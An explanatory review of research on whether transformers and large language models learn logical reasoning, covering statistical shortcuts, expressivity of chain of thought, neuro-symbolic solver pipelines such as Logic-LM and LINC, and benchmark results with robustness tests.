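On the largest of four hand-written sets of rules about electrical circuits, the network trained to depth five scored 76.7%, while the network trained only to depth one scored 97.5%. Clark and colleagues traced almost all the errors to a kind of question that was very rare in the training data. They left open whether their networks were really reasoning and claimed only that a transformer could reproduce the answers of a formal reasoner.

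### The same problems, sampled differently

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested that more modest claim. Each problem used 5 to 30 adjectives, a list of facts such as "Alice is happy", and rules with one to three conditions, with a reasoning depth of up to six. Zhang, Li and colleagues generated the problems in two ways. The "rules first" method picked facts and rules at random and then computed what followed. The "answers first" method decided at random which adjectives were true of Alice and then picked facts and rules consistent with those choices. Both methods can produce any problem in the set, but with different frequencies.

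The team trained BERT, a pretrained transformer similar to RoBERTa, on 560,000 problems from each method, minus those it set aside for testing.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
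| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Answers first, slightly altered | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

A system that had learned to apply the rules would do equally well in every row, because the logic is always the same. BERT's accuracy fell close to 50%, the level expected from guessing, on deep problems from an unfamiliar source. Training on both kinds of problem did not fix this, since the failure returned after a small change to the "answers first" method.

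Zhang and colleagues attributed the failure to statistical features, which are properties of a problem that predict its answer without any reasoning. One such feature is the number of rules. Suppose that Alice is kind, and the question is whether she is brave. With only the rule "if kind, then tall", this can't be proved, so the answer is false. Adding the rule "if tall, then brave" makes the answer true, and no further rule can make it false again. Problems with many rules are therefore more likely to have the answer "true". In the "rules first" data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80 rules, so a program could get nearly all of the 80-rule problems right just by counting rules.

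To check whether BERT used this cue, the team built a training set in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. BERT's accuracy on "answers first" problems of depth six rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. This is good evidence that the cue mattered, but also that it was one of several. The number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule also predict the answer. Removing several cues together quickly requires much more data. Among problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average number of conditions, 99.1% had the answer "true", and balancing that group alone would take at least 56 times as much generated data.

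RuleTaker's main test problems came from the same generator as its training problems, so it could have scored highly on them by using cues of this kind.

### What a transformer can compute and what it learns

BERT was large enough to solve these problems. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer carries out one round of inference, adding every fact that follows from those already known. This version solved every problem up to depth ten, although the same architecture had failed to learn the task from examples.

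The construction also shows that the number of layers in a transformer limits how many steps can depend on one another, because the transformer processes all the words of its input at once, layer by layer. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that, with numbers of limited precision, a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems that many processors working in parallel could solve in constant time, however long the input. This parallel design also makes it practical to train transformers at a huge scale, so other designs that train as efficiently will probably have similar limits.

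Written intermediate steps raise the bound, because the network runs again for each new word. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), *T* written steps allow about *T* computations in sequence. In its experiments, transformers without written steps needed a great many layers to solve tasks thought to be inherently sequential, or could not solve them at all. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much different numbers of steps help. Some of their results rely on slightly generalized transformers and standard conjectures about complexity. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) covers the case with no limit on the number of steps.

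| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Problems solvable in constant parallel time |
| About log *n* | Slightly more |
| About *n* | Also every task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking five shuffled cups |
| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
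| No limit | Anything that a computer program can compute |

In the proofs for the lower rows, the transformer typically imitates a simple computer and uses the text it writes as memory. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes another way to gain sequential steps, in which transformers pass their internal values through the same layers repeatedly without producing any text.

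These theorems show which functions a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights, but they don't guarantee that training will find that setting. Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces errors on the examples, and a mixture of statistical cues can give the right answer on almost all of them. Once the model relies on those cues, switching to the real rule would reduce the error only slightly, and a series of small adjustments may never reach it. The theorems therefore can't explain why BERT failed at depth six, which was well within what its 12 layers could compute.

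### A single rule, learned from scratch

Pirozelli and Cozman (2025), in *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models*, removed two complications from the earlier experiments. They trained their transformers from scratch, so knowledge of English could not help the models. They also gave every problem the same number of facts and rules, so counting these could not help either. The only rule of logic was modus ponens: if *p* is true and *p* implies *q*, then *q* is true.

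Each problem is a string of letters. In "ceynpybpzvscvz", the first letter is the starting fact, the last is the final fact, and each pair between them is a rule, so "ey" means that *e* implies *y*. The rules lead from *c* to *v* and then to *s*. The answer is "true" because this chain has two steps, whereas in a "false" problem it stops after one. The string also contains a matching chain that runs backwards from the final fact, and two irrelevant rules.

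Transformers learned this two-step task almost perfectly from 900,000 of about a trillion possible examples. A single layer was enough if it had 48 attention heads (units that each compute their own pattern of attention). On three-step problems, the networks reached near-perfect accuracy on the training examples but consistently failed on new ones, even after up to 10,000 passes through the data. A shortage of layers is unlikely to be the cause, because Zhang and colleagues' construction needs only about one layer per step.

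Pirozelli and Cozman suspect that their networks never chained steps. They think attention heads detect individual rules, and the rest of the network has learned which combinations make a valid chain. They estimate that this requires learning at least 422,500 combinations for two steps and about 274 million for three, which would explain why the method breaks down. The evidence is suggestive but limited. It comes partly from attention patterns in two networks chosen because they were fairly easy to interpret, and even those patterns did not account for all the correct answers. RoBERTa also handled three-step problems without difficulty, although it had the advantage of pretraining and perhaps statistical cues.

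Pirozelli and Cozman also left the letter *p* out of training and then tested the networks on problems containing it. No network scored above 93%, which the researchers took as another sign of a shortcut. But training had never adjusted the networks' representation of *p*, so a network could have learned the right procedure and still made mistakes when the letter appeared.

### Symbols that were absent from training

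A symbolic solver works equally well whatever its symbols are named. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) studied why transformers lack this property and how to give it to them. They trained ten-layer transformers from scratch on problems made by the "rules first" method, with up to 20 symbols and 40 rules each. The networks learned to write out each inference before answering, which removes the limit on sequential steps. The vocabulary included 100 symbols that never appeared in training.

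All the networks did well with familiar symbols, but a standard transformer failed if even one symbol was new. In one example, the facts included "enchanting", and a rule led from "enchanting" to the new symbol. Instead, the network wrote that "enchanting" leads to "perfect", which no rule stated, and eventually answered "no". The new symbols had never been the right next word during training, so the network had learned not to write them.

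A less obvious problem appeared when all the symbols were new. A transformer stores a vector for each symbol and chooses its next word by comparing its own output with these vectors. Lazić and colleagues found that the vectors of unused symbols become almost identical during training, so the network can hardly tell them apart. They proved that, for a basic training method, each step changes the distance between two such vectors *u* and *v* by at most this factor:

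```
distance(u, v) after ≤ (1 − λη + η r² p) · distance(u, v) before
```

Here η is the size of the training step, λ is the strength of weight decay (a standard technique that keeps shrinking all weights toward zero), *r* is the maximum length of the network's output vector, and *p* is the highest probability that the network gives to either symbol on any training example. As the network improves, *p* approaches zero. Once *r*²*p* is smaller than λ, the factor is below one and the vectors move closer together. In experiments with a more common training method, the collapse occurred even without weight decay.

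Three changes helped:

- A copying mechanism gives the network a direct route from a symbol in the problem to the same symbol in its output.
- Training on more symbols, up to 9,600 instead of 150, makes it harder to rely on particular ones.
- Freezing the symbol vectors at their random starting values, or resetting them every 100 steps, prevents the collapse.

The copying mechanism and the largest vocabulary were enough for problems with one new symbol. When every symbol was new, they worked only if the researchers also froze or reset the vectors. With frozen vectors, all the networks could handle new symbols, and those with the copying mechanism were more accurate.

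The repaired networks are still end-to-end neural systems, so fixing this weakness does not require a symbolic component. However, freezing the vectors made small transformers considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Resetting the vectors only early in training worked nearly as well on the logic problems, provided that the network had the copying mechanism and the vocabulary was not the smallest tested. The remedy also does not work for every kind of new name. When symbols consisted of several tokens, networks made more errors on symbols just one token longer than those in training, and some networks cut the longer symbols short.

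The collapse also occurs in Google's Gemma 3 language models, which have 99 unused tokens. In the smallest model, the average similarity between the vectors of these tokens was 0.78, where 1 means they point in the same direction, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest model, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with unused tokens as symbols, and fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters.

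### Longer and shorter proofs

*Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2026) tests whether networks can handle proofs of unfamiliar length, then presents a hybrid that tolerates the networks' mistakes. The tests use syllogisms, arguments in which each sentence relates two groups by "all", "no", "some" or "some … not", as in "no herons are fish". Proofs vary in length because "all" sentences form chains: all *a* are *b*, all *b* are *c*, and so on.

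Each problem had about 40 premises, with invented words for the terms, and a conclusion that followed from them. In one task, the model had to select exactly the premises that the proof needs. In the other, it had to find a sentence for a proof by contradiction that follows from the premises but would be false if the conclusion were false. The team trained two pretrained language models on these tasks, the small T5 and the larger GPT-4o-mini. They trained some versions on every chain length. They trained others without the five shortest or the five longest lengths for each type of syllogism, then tested them on the missing lengths.

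| Test | Were these lengths in training? | Premises: T5 | Premises: GPT-4o-mini | Contradiction: T5 | Contradiction: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chains | Yes | 99% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Short chains | No | 84% | 76% | 67% | 85% |
| Long chains | Yes | 79% | 83% | 76% | 88% |
| Long chains | No | 80% | 82% | 71% | 86% |

Long chains were hard whether or not the networks had trained on them, so unfamiliarity was not the main difficulty. Short chains were easy for networks that had trained on them, but leaving them out of training lowered scores on them by 13 to 32 points. This is logically odd, since every long chain contains shorter ones. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues concluded that the networks can extend a pattern but can't break it into smaller parts.

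The losses were concentrated in certain types of syllogism. An example of one type is "all herons are birds, all cats are mammals, and some herons are not mammals, so some birds are not cats." On short problems of this type, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in selecting premises fell from 91% to 20%. Its accuracy on a plain chain of "all" sentences was still 89%.

Part of the gap comes from strict scoring. GPT-4o-mini often listed the right premises along with some unnecessary ones, which still allows a valid proof. Accepting those answers would raise its score on unfamiliar short chains by 9 points, and by 26 points at the shortest length. A network trained only on long lists of premises may have learned to write long lists. Other errors were worse. In every experiment, at least 65% of the wrong answers without unnecessary premises included a premise that was not in the problem.

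Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning*, trained small language models to select premises, with three solved examples of the same type of inference before each question. These models generalized better than models trained on the same examples one at a time. They also outscored GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, but neither had been trained on the task.

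In the hybrid system of Vargas Guzmán and colleagues, a symbolic prover builds the proof and neural networks only make suggestions. One network proposes a short list of premises, and the prover looks for a proof using only those. Another proposes sentences for a proof by contradiction, and the prover tries those sentences first. If the search fails, the prover starts again with all the premises. A bad suggestion can therefore waste time, but it can't produce a wrong answer or make the prover miss a proof.

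On about 2,000 valid conclusions, the prover alone needed a geometric mean of around 500,000 steps, while the hybrid needed about 250. With networks trained without short chains, the hybrid needed about 500 steps using GPT-4o-mini and 1,260 using T5. Networks that are too unreliable to provide the answer can therefore still eliminate most of the search.

The thousandfold saving probably overstates the practical benefit. It does not count the computation that the networks use, and the comparison was with a basic prover that tries steps in no particular order. It also applies only to valid conclusions, because the prover must still exhaust every possibility before rejecting an invalid one, whatever the networks suggest. Because all the sentences came from fixed templates, the hybrid could convert them into logic without error, which is seldom possible with ordinary English.

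## Language models with and without a logic solver

Large pretrained language models handle ordinary English far better than small transformers trained on generated puzzles, so they can also translate problems into a solver's input language. In 2023, adding a solver raised GPT-4's accuracy by 8 to 12 points on four of five logic benchmarks. Two years later, the strongest models solved nearly all the problems in three standard benchmarks without a solver. Solvers still improved accuracy on longer deductions and on puzzles with very many possible arrangements.

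### Logic-LM and the gains of 2023

Most later systems resemble the one in *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023). A language model reads one to five worked examples and a description of a formal language, then translates the problem into that language. A solver runs on the translation, and either a fixed rule or the language model matches the solver's output to one of the answer options.

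The formal language depends on the problem. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, the model lists each book's possible positions and turns each clue into a constraint:

```
blue_book   ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
yellow_book ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
blue_book > yellow_book     (the blue book is to the right of the yellow book)
```

The solver tries positions until every constraint holds, so the language model never has to plan the search. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with each method.

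| Benchmark | Problems | Solver | Chain of thought | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Five-step chains about invented categories | Pyke, a rule engine | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | Facts and rules much like RuleTaker's, up to five steps | Pyke | 68.1% | 79.7% |
| FOLIO | Logic problems written by experts | Prover9, a theorem prover | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | Objects to put in order from clues | A constraint solver | 75.3% | 87.6% |
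| AR-LSAT | Questions from a law school admission test | Z3, a general-purpose solver | 35.1% | 43.0% |

Pan and colleagues suggest that chain of thought works best when reasoning can move steadily forward from the facts. Ordering puzzles often require making an assumption and then ruling it out, which a solver does routinely. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's lead over chain of thought grew from 7% on problems that needed no inference to 39% on those that needed the most steps. Logic-LM had no such lead on PrOntoQA. The solver could run all of GPT-4's translations of those problems into logic, so the errors probably came from formulas that were valid but misstated the problem.

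A translation can also fail to run, and systems handle this differently. Logic-LM can return the solver's error message to the model and ask for a correction. If the formulas still don't run, it uses a chain of thought instead. Only a third of GPT-4's AR-LSAT translations ran at the first attempt, so most of the Logic-LM answers in that row came from chains of thought. LINC has the model translate each problem several times and takes a majority vote. SatLM, another system from 2023, uses neither retries nor votes.

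Retrying a translation mostly fixes its grammar. On FOLIO, 79.9% of GPT-4's translations ran without retries and 85.8% ran with them, but accuracy among those that ran fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. Chen instead prevented grammatical errors by blocking any symbol that the formal language did not allow at that point in the translation. The share of questions without an answer fell from 17.8% to 1.5%, although the version with blocking also used a different model for translation.

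Other early systems had larger reported gains on ProofWriter than Logic-LM's 11.55 points. According to Wang and colleagues, LINC gained 26.0 points with GPT-4. CLOVER, a 2024 system that translates complex sentences piece by piece and checks the meaning of the result, gained 18.7 points with GPT-4o.

### The same benchmarks with models from 2025

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-5. They used 600 problems from ProofWriter, 500 from PrOntoQA and 300 from LogicalDeduction, and averaged the results of three runs.

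Each method used the single pass described earlier. A fixed program converted the model's formulas into the solver's notation, and if the formulas were malformed, the answer was a random guess.

| Model | ProofWriter, alone | ProofWriter, with solver | LogicalDeduction, alone | LogicalDeduction, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.43% | 98.66% | 100% | 99.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.40% | 98.66% | 99.67% | 98.67% |
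| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96.87% | 98.61% | 100% | 99.33% |
| GPT-5 | 98.60% | 98.66% | 100% | 99.56% |

All four models scored 100% on PrOntoQA both with and without the solver. On LogicalDeduction, each model solved one to three fewer of the 300 problems with the solver. The solver raised GPT-5's score on ProofWriter by 0.06 points, which is less than the variation between its runs.

The large gains of 2023 disappeared because chain-of-thought scores rose, from 68% for GPT-4 to between 96% and 99%. Better training for reasoning is the most likely cause of the rise. The models may also have known the benchmarks too well, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because these had been public for years. The strict protocol cannot explain the disappearance. Logic-LM's 11.55-point gain also came from a version without retries, and the fallback hardly mattered because 99% of GPT-4's ProofWriter translations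 ran.

The scores are now too high for the benchmarks to distinguish the two approaches. Three models had identical ProofWriter scores with the solver, which suggests that their few remaining errors came from something they shared, such as the program that converts the formulas.

### Longer deductions

For a harder test, Wang and colleagues generated new problems with up to 17 steps. Their generator builds a proof backwards from a conclusion, checks it with a symbolic prover, and has a language model turn the formulas into a short story. In one problem, a baker called Mason "measures precisely or mixes ingredients", and the question is whether he makes unfrosted cakes. The possible answers are "true", "false" and "uncertain".

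| Inference steps | Chain of thought | With solver | Solver's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 0.7 points |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 0.7 points |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 5.3 points |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 8.3 points |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 14.3 points |

The two methods were about equal up to five steps, the limit of the standard benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues do not name the model where they report these results, but in their appendices they attribute the chain-of-thought errors to GPT-5, which presumably did the translations as well. The depth result therefore seems to describe one model from 2025, not language models in general.

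Since depth doesn't make the solver less reliable, the decline in the solver route must come from translation. Longer problems contain more sentences, and the model has to define each predicate once and use it consistently. If it translates each necessary sentence correctly 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it will get all of the necessary sentences right 90% of the time when there are five, but only 71% of the time when there are 17. These figures are illustrative, but a small error rate like this can produce a decline of about the size observed.

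The results for each answer fit this explanation. If one link in a proof is missing, the solver can't reach the conclusion and returns "uncertain". On the deepest problems, the solver method was right 98% of the time when the correct answer was "uncertain", but only 58% of the time when it was "true" and 56% when it was "false". Chain of thought showed the same pattern more strongly, at 94%, 43% and 29%. Both methods would have scored much lower overall if every correct answer had been "true" or "false".

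To see how chains of thought failed, the researchers had four language models classify 169 of GPT-5's errors. Invalid inferences and misread premises made up 76% of them. Invented facts accounted for about half of the errors on the shallowest problems but only 5% on the deepest. In the deepest group, 5 of the 40 errors examined were empty, cut-off or incoherent outputs, which have little to do with logic. If that share holds for all the errors at this depth, they account for about five points of the 14-point gap.

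Distractors had less effect than depth. On problems with six to nine steps, adding facts and rules about other people produced no clear trend for either method. Adding irrelevant lines of reasoning lowered chain of thought from 83.0% to 77.0% as the number of distractors grew, and the solver route from 86.7% to 83.7%. The number of rules mattered more:

| Rules in the problem | Chain of thought | With solver |
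|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| 12–31 | 65.1% | 75.7% |

This second comparison can't isolate the effect of rules, because problems with many rules tend to be harder in other ways too.

### How the design could have affected the result

The solver prompt contained three worked examples, while the chain-of-thought prompt had none. This could favor the solver, since examples can greatly affect translation. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) found that a single example raised GPT-4o's accuracy on logic-grid puzzles from 38.1% to 71.7% when it used a Python constraint solver.

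Wang and colleagues checked for this bias on the three standard benchmarks by giving the chain-of-thought models examples too. No score changed by more than a point, although GPT-5 reached 99.6% on ProofWriter, which was higher than its score with a solver. They don't report a similar check for the long deductions, where there was much more room for examples to help.

A second choice probably favored chain of thought. To remove badly worded problems, the researchers had a language model answer each problem directly from the English text, and they discarded those where the model's answer differed from the solver's. This would have removed some faulty problems, but also sound ones that were hard to solve without a solver. A language model had therefore already answered every remaining problem correctly, if only by luck, including the 41% of the deepest problems that chain of thought then got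 wrong. This means 59% is not the highest score the method could reach.

The way the problems were made helps the solver. Each began as a set of formulas, so it can always be translated back into formulas, and its sentences are fairly plain. Wang and colleagues therefore call the solver's advantage an upper bound. However, their ban on retries hurts the solver.

These biases don't all favor the same side, and their sizes are unknown. The 14-point lead at the greatest depth is large enough to be persuasive, but the five-point lead at six to nine steps is less so. Chain of thought scored 78.7% on those problems without distractors but 80% to 84% with distractors (facts and rules about other people), so a difference of a few points may mean little.

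### Smaller models as translators

If the solver does the reasoning, a smaller model might be enough for the translation. Wang and colleagues tested open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and concluded that those with 14 to 32 billion could nearly match GPT-5. That conclusion relies mainly on accuracy among translations that the solver accepted, and the results across all problems are more mixed. Each cell below shows a model's accuracy without the solver, then with it.

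| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% → 95.0% | 95.6% → 97.6% | 86.3% → 96.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 80.5% → 88.8% | 98.8% → 89.6% | 89.0% → 80.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.8% → 45.0% | 99.6% → 59.0% | 98.0% → 74.0% |

Qwen3-32B's results support the claim, since the solver brought it within four points of GPT-5 on every benchmark. Gemma3-27B did better with the solver on one benchmark and worse on two. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, solved almost everything without the solver and did far worse with it. Evidently, a model that can reason through a problem can't always write it in the required notation.

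The smallest models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly failed at grammar and often wrote formulas that the solver could not read, although Qwen3 was already fairly reliable at 4 billion. The versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters almost never produced usable formulas, because they kept trying to solve the problem in English. Wang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's training rewarded reasoning more than following instructions. Larger models rarely failed at grammar, and their remaining errors were mostly in meaning.

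### Logic grids and satisfiability

Solving logic-grid puzzles takes a lot of search but few long proofs. A typical puzzle has several houses in a row, each with a different owner, pet and drink, and the task is to find the only arrangement that fits the clues. With *N* houses and *M* attributes there are (*N*!)^*M* possible arrangements, or about 10¹⁷ for six houses and six attributes. The ZebraLogic benchmark contains 1,000 of these puzzles, ranging from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six.

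He and Wang report that a solver raised GPT-4o's score on this benchmark from 28.2% with chain of thought to 71.7%, and from 8.9% to 62.1% on the hard puzzles. CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model, scored 35.2% with a solver, higher than GPT-4o without one. On EntailmentBank, where the task is to connect everyday facts through unstated links, GPT-4o did worse with a solver, scoring 27.4% compared with 81.8% with chain of thought. He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem requires a large search and leaves few facts unstated.

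GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, however. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved 91.7% of ZebraLogic without a solver. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) reached 97.9% on the same benchmark by combining their solver with Devstral Small 2, an open model with only 24 billion parameters.

Their system gives the model a function for each of the eight types of clue in these puzzles, and the model turns every clue into a function call. The system also uses the fact that each puzzle has exactly one solution. If the solver finds no solution, at least one call is too strict or wrong. If it finds several, at least one call is missing or too weak. In both cases the model has to revise its calls. This check catches some errors of meaning, which Logic-LM's error messages could not, but it works only because the researchers knew the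 clue types and the number of solutions in advance.

Their direct comparisons with models working alone are less informative, because each answer on ZebraLogic was limited to 4,096 tokens and reasoning models often need more than that to finish. Under this limit, the hybrid using the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved none of the largest ZebraLogic puzzles. With a limit of 30,720 tokens, it solved 73% of the smaller half of a new set of even larger puzzles. The lower limit must have caused the earlier failures, and it probably reduced the scores of models working alone as well.

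A solver can also check a model's work at each step. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Haiku state one deduction at a time. A small program rejected contradictions, automatically filled in whatever followed, and gave a hint by pointing to the undecided cell with the fewest options left. In an ablation, the model solved every puzzle with the hints alone and 72% with checking alone. It apparently made sound deductions but often had trouble choosing where to look next.

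The paper's main comparison, 97% against 0% for chain of thought on 35 ZebraLogic puzzles, calls for caution. In experiments by Skaisgiris and colleagues, several small models solved over 90% of the easiest ZebraLogic puzzles without a solver, so the 0% score may reflect the choice of puzzles or a problem in reading the answers.

Satisfiability problems need no translation because they are already formulas. Each formula is made up of clauses, which are short lists of alternatives such as "*a*, or not *b*, or *c*", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave more than 2,700 formulas with three alternatives per clause to 12 models, including GPT-5. Many models did well by calling nearly every formula satisfiable, which is usually right when a formula has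 few clauses.

The researchers paired formulas that were almost identical, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only if a model judged both correctly, so a model that always answers "satisfiable" scores zero. GPT-5 did well on small formulas, but the models had very limited success beyond about 25 variables. When each clause had only two alternatives, which makes the problem much easier, GPT-5 and some other reasoning models remained highly accurate beyond 50 variables. The solver MiniSat supplied the correct answers for all the formulas, including some with 75 variables.

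*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found the same bias in Llama-3.3-70B, which called 88% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable.

None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026, so the depth or size at which a solver starts to help has probably changed since.

### Checking a proof and checking a chain of thought

Checking an answer produced with a solver mostly means checking the formulas. Logic-LM makes this easier by writing each formula next to the English sentence it came from. The reader still has to check every sentence that matters and, if a language model reports the solver's result, check that report too. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes two runs of such a pipeline on ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles. The language model miscopied a correct table from the solver on 91 puzzles in one run and 66 in the other.

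A reader can follow a chain of thought without knowing formal notation, but must check every inference, including the step to the final answer. In one example from Usmanova and colleagues, a model worked out that Adam was the engineer but then answered that he was the teacher.

A model can also choose the right answer after a reasoning error. Wang and colleagues show Claude Sonnet 4 interpreting "the limousine is older than the sedan" to mean that the limousine is newer, and still choosing the right option. Either a later step corrected the mistake or the answer didn't depend on it. An essay in Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), describes the science of what reasoning models do as far from settled.

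Anyone can check some answers without knowing how the system found them, for example by testing a completed logic grid against its clues or putting a proposed set of values into a formula. The answers "uncertain" and "unsatisfiable" usually can't be checked so easily, because they mean that no proof or solution exists. For these answers, a solver's exhaustive search is worth much more than a written explanation.

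*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a chain of thought a solver can confirm. A language model translates each step into formulas, and a solver tests whether the step's conclusion follows from the premises and any stated background knowledge. On PrOntoQA, Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of questions correctly, but 64% of its steps failed this check. On ProofWriter, GPT-5-nano answered 100% of questions correctly, but 25% of its steps failed.

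A correct step can fail the check if the translation is faulty or the solver can't decide. The high failure rates therefore don't prove that the models reasoned badly, but they do mean that a correct answer is poor evidence that a solver can verify the chain behind it.

LogicTrack also makes the model rewrite any step in the chain that scores too low on the check. (*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) instead uses solver feedback on individual deductions during training.) With LogicTrack, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 54% to 80%. For Gemini 2.5 on FOLIO, the share of unconfirmed steps fell from 76% to 28%, but accuracy also fell, from 79.3% to 77.6%. Steps that are easier to verify don't always lead to better answers. A language model also still writes the formulas that the solver checks.

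## Changed wording, missing premises and translation errors

In an experiment with five small open models, replacing the nouns in logic problems with implausible ones barely affected a neuro-symbolic system but often hurt purely neural methods. The neuro-symbolic system was still less accurate than chain of thought on every model, with either wording. Solver pipelines perform poorly under other changes, such as using two words for the same thing or leaving out a fact that any reader would supply.

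### The same logic with implausible nouns

In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) used problems from FOLIO, each of which gives several premises in English and a conclusion that is true, false or uncertain. Another team had already replaced important nouns in 81 of these problems with implausible ones, without changing the logic. For example, "all herons are birds" might become "all herons are teapots", with "teapots" replacing "birds" throughout the problem.

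The neuro-symbolic system was LINC, which uses the theorem prover Prover9. The three neural methods were answering directly, using chain of thought, and writing formulas but answering without the prover. Every method had eight worked examples and ten attempts at each problem, with the final answer chosen by majority vote. LINC's vote left out translations that Prover9 couldn't read. Each cell below gives accuracy with ordinary nouns, then with implausible ones.

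| Model | Direct answer | Formulas without prover | Chain of thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.19% → 44.44% | 87.65% → 65.43% | 87.65% → 61.73% | 60.49% → 56.79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.95% → 65.43% | 86.42% → 76.54% | 87.65% → 86.42% | 66.67% → 66.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.42% → 48.15% | 87.65% → 72.84% | 92.59% → 72.84% | 60.49% → 55.56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.12% → 72.84% | 87.65% → 75.31% | 92.59% → 90.12% | 69.14% → 66.67% |
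| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.59% → 81.48% | 91.37% → 86.42% | 88.89% → 90.12% | 70.37% → 74.07% |

With Mistral, chain of thought lost 21 of the 81 problems and LINC lost three. Direct answers got significantly worse on all five models and chain of thought only on Mistral and Llama, while none of LINC's changes was statistically significant. LINC's stability seems to come from the prover, since models that wrote formulas but didn't use the prover lost 5 to 22 points.

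Two things might explain why odd nouns hurt a neural method. FOLIO is public, so the models may have seen the original problems in training. They may also judge an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a chain of thought in which a model defended an invalid argument about cows and birds, apparently because birds obviously aren't cows. A 2026 competition measured this bias with 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and believability. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organizers lowered a system's score if believability affected its answers.

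Robustness in this experiment means only that a score changes little. Even with implausible nouns, chain of thought outscored LINC on every model, by 5 to 23 points. LINC's stability would matter more in a comparison with direct answers, which LINC beat on the altered problems with three of the five models.

### The full FOLIO set and a combined method

The 81 problems were fairly easy, so Bansal and colleagues also used FOLIO's full validation set of 204 problems, which has no implausible version. They suspected that LINC's translations were the weak point and designed a combined method, NSCoT, to improve them. The model writes a sentence explaining what each premise means before writing its formula. As in LINC, Prover9 then derives the answer. In one worked example, the premise "all paper is woodware" is followed by the explanation that paper is a subset of woodware, and then by the formula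 "for every *x*, if *x* is paper, *x* is woodware".

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | LINC | NSCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.43% | 56.37% | 52.94% | 53.92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.31% | 70.59% | 58.33% | 66.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.33% | 70.59% | 58.33% | 68.14% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.22% | 77.45% | 57.35% | 63.24% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66.18% | 75.49% | 68.14% | 71.08% |

Chain of thought beat LINC on all five models, by an average of 11 points. NSCoT halved that gap. NSCoT's advantage over LINC grew slightly with the number of premises, which suggests that the explanations help most with complicated problems. A likely reason the rest of the gap remained is that the model explains one premise at a time, while many translation errors are mismatches between premises. Prover9 couldn't read NSCoT's formulas in 366 of 2,040 attempts, slightly more than the 341 for LINC. On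 the 81 easier problems with ordinary nouns, NSCoT beat LINC on only one model.

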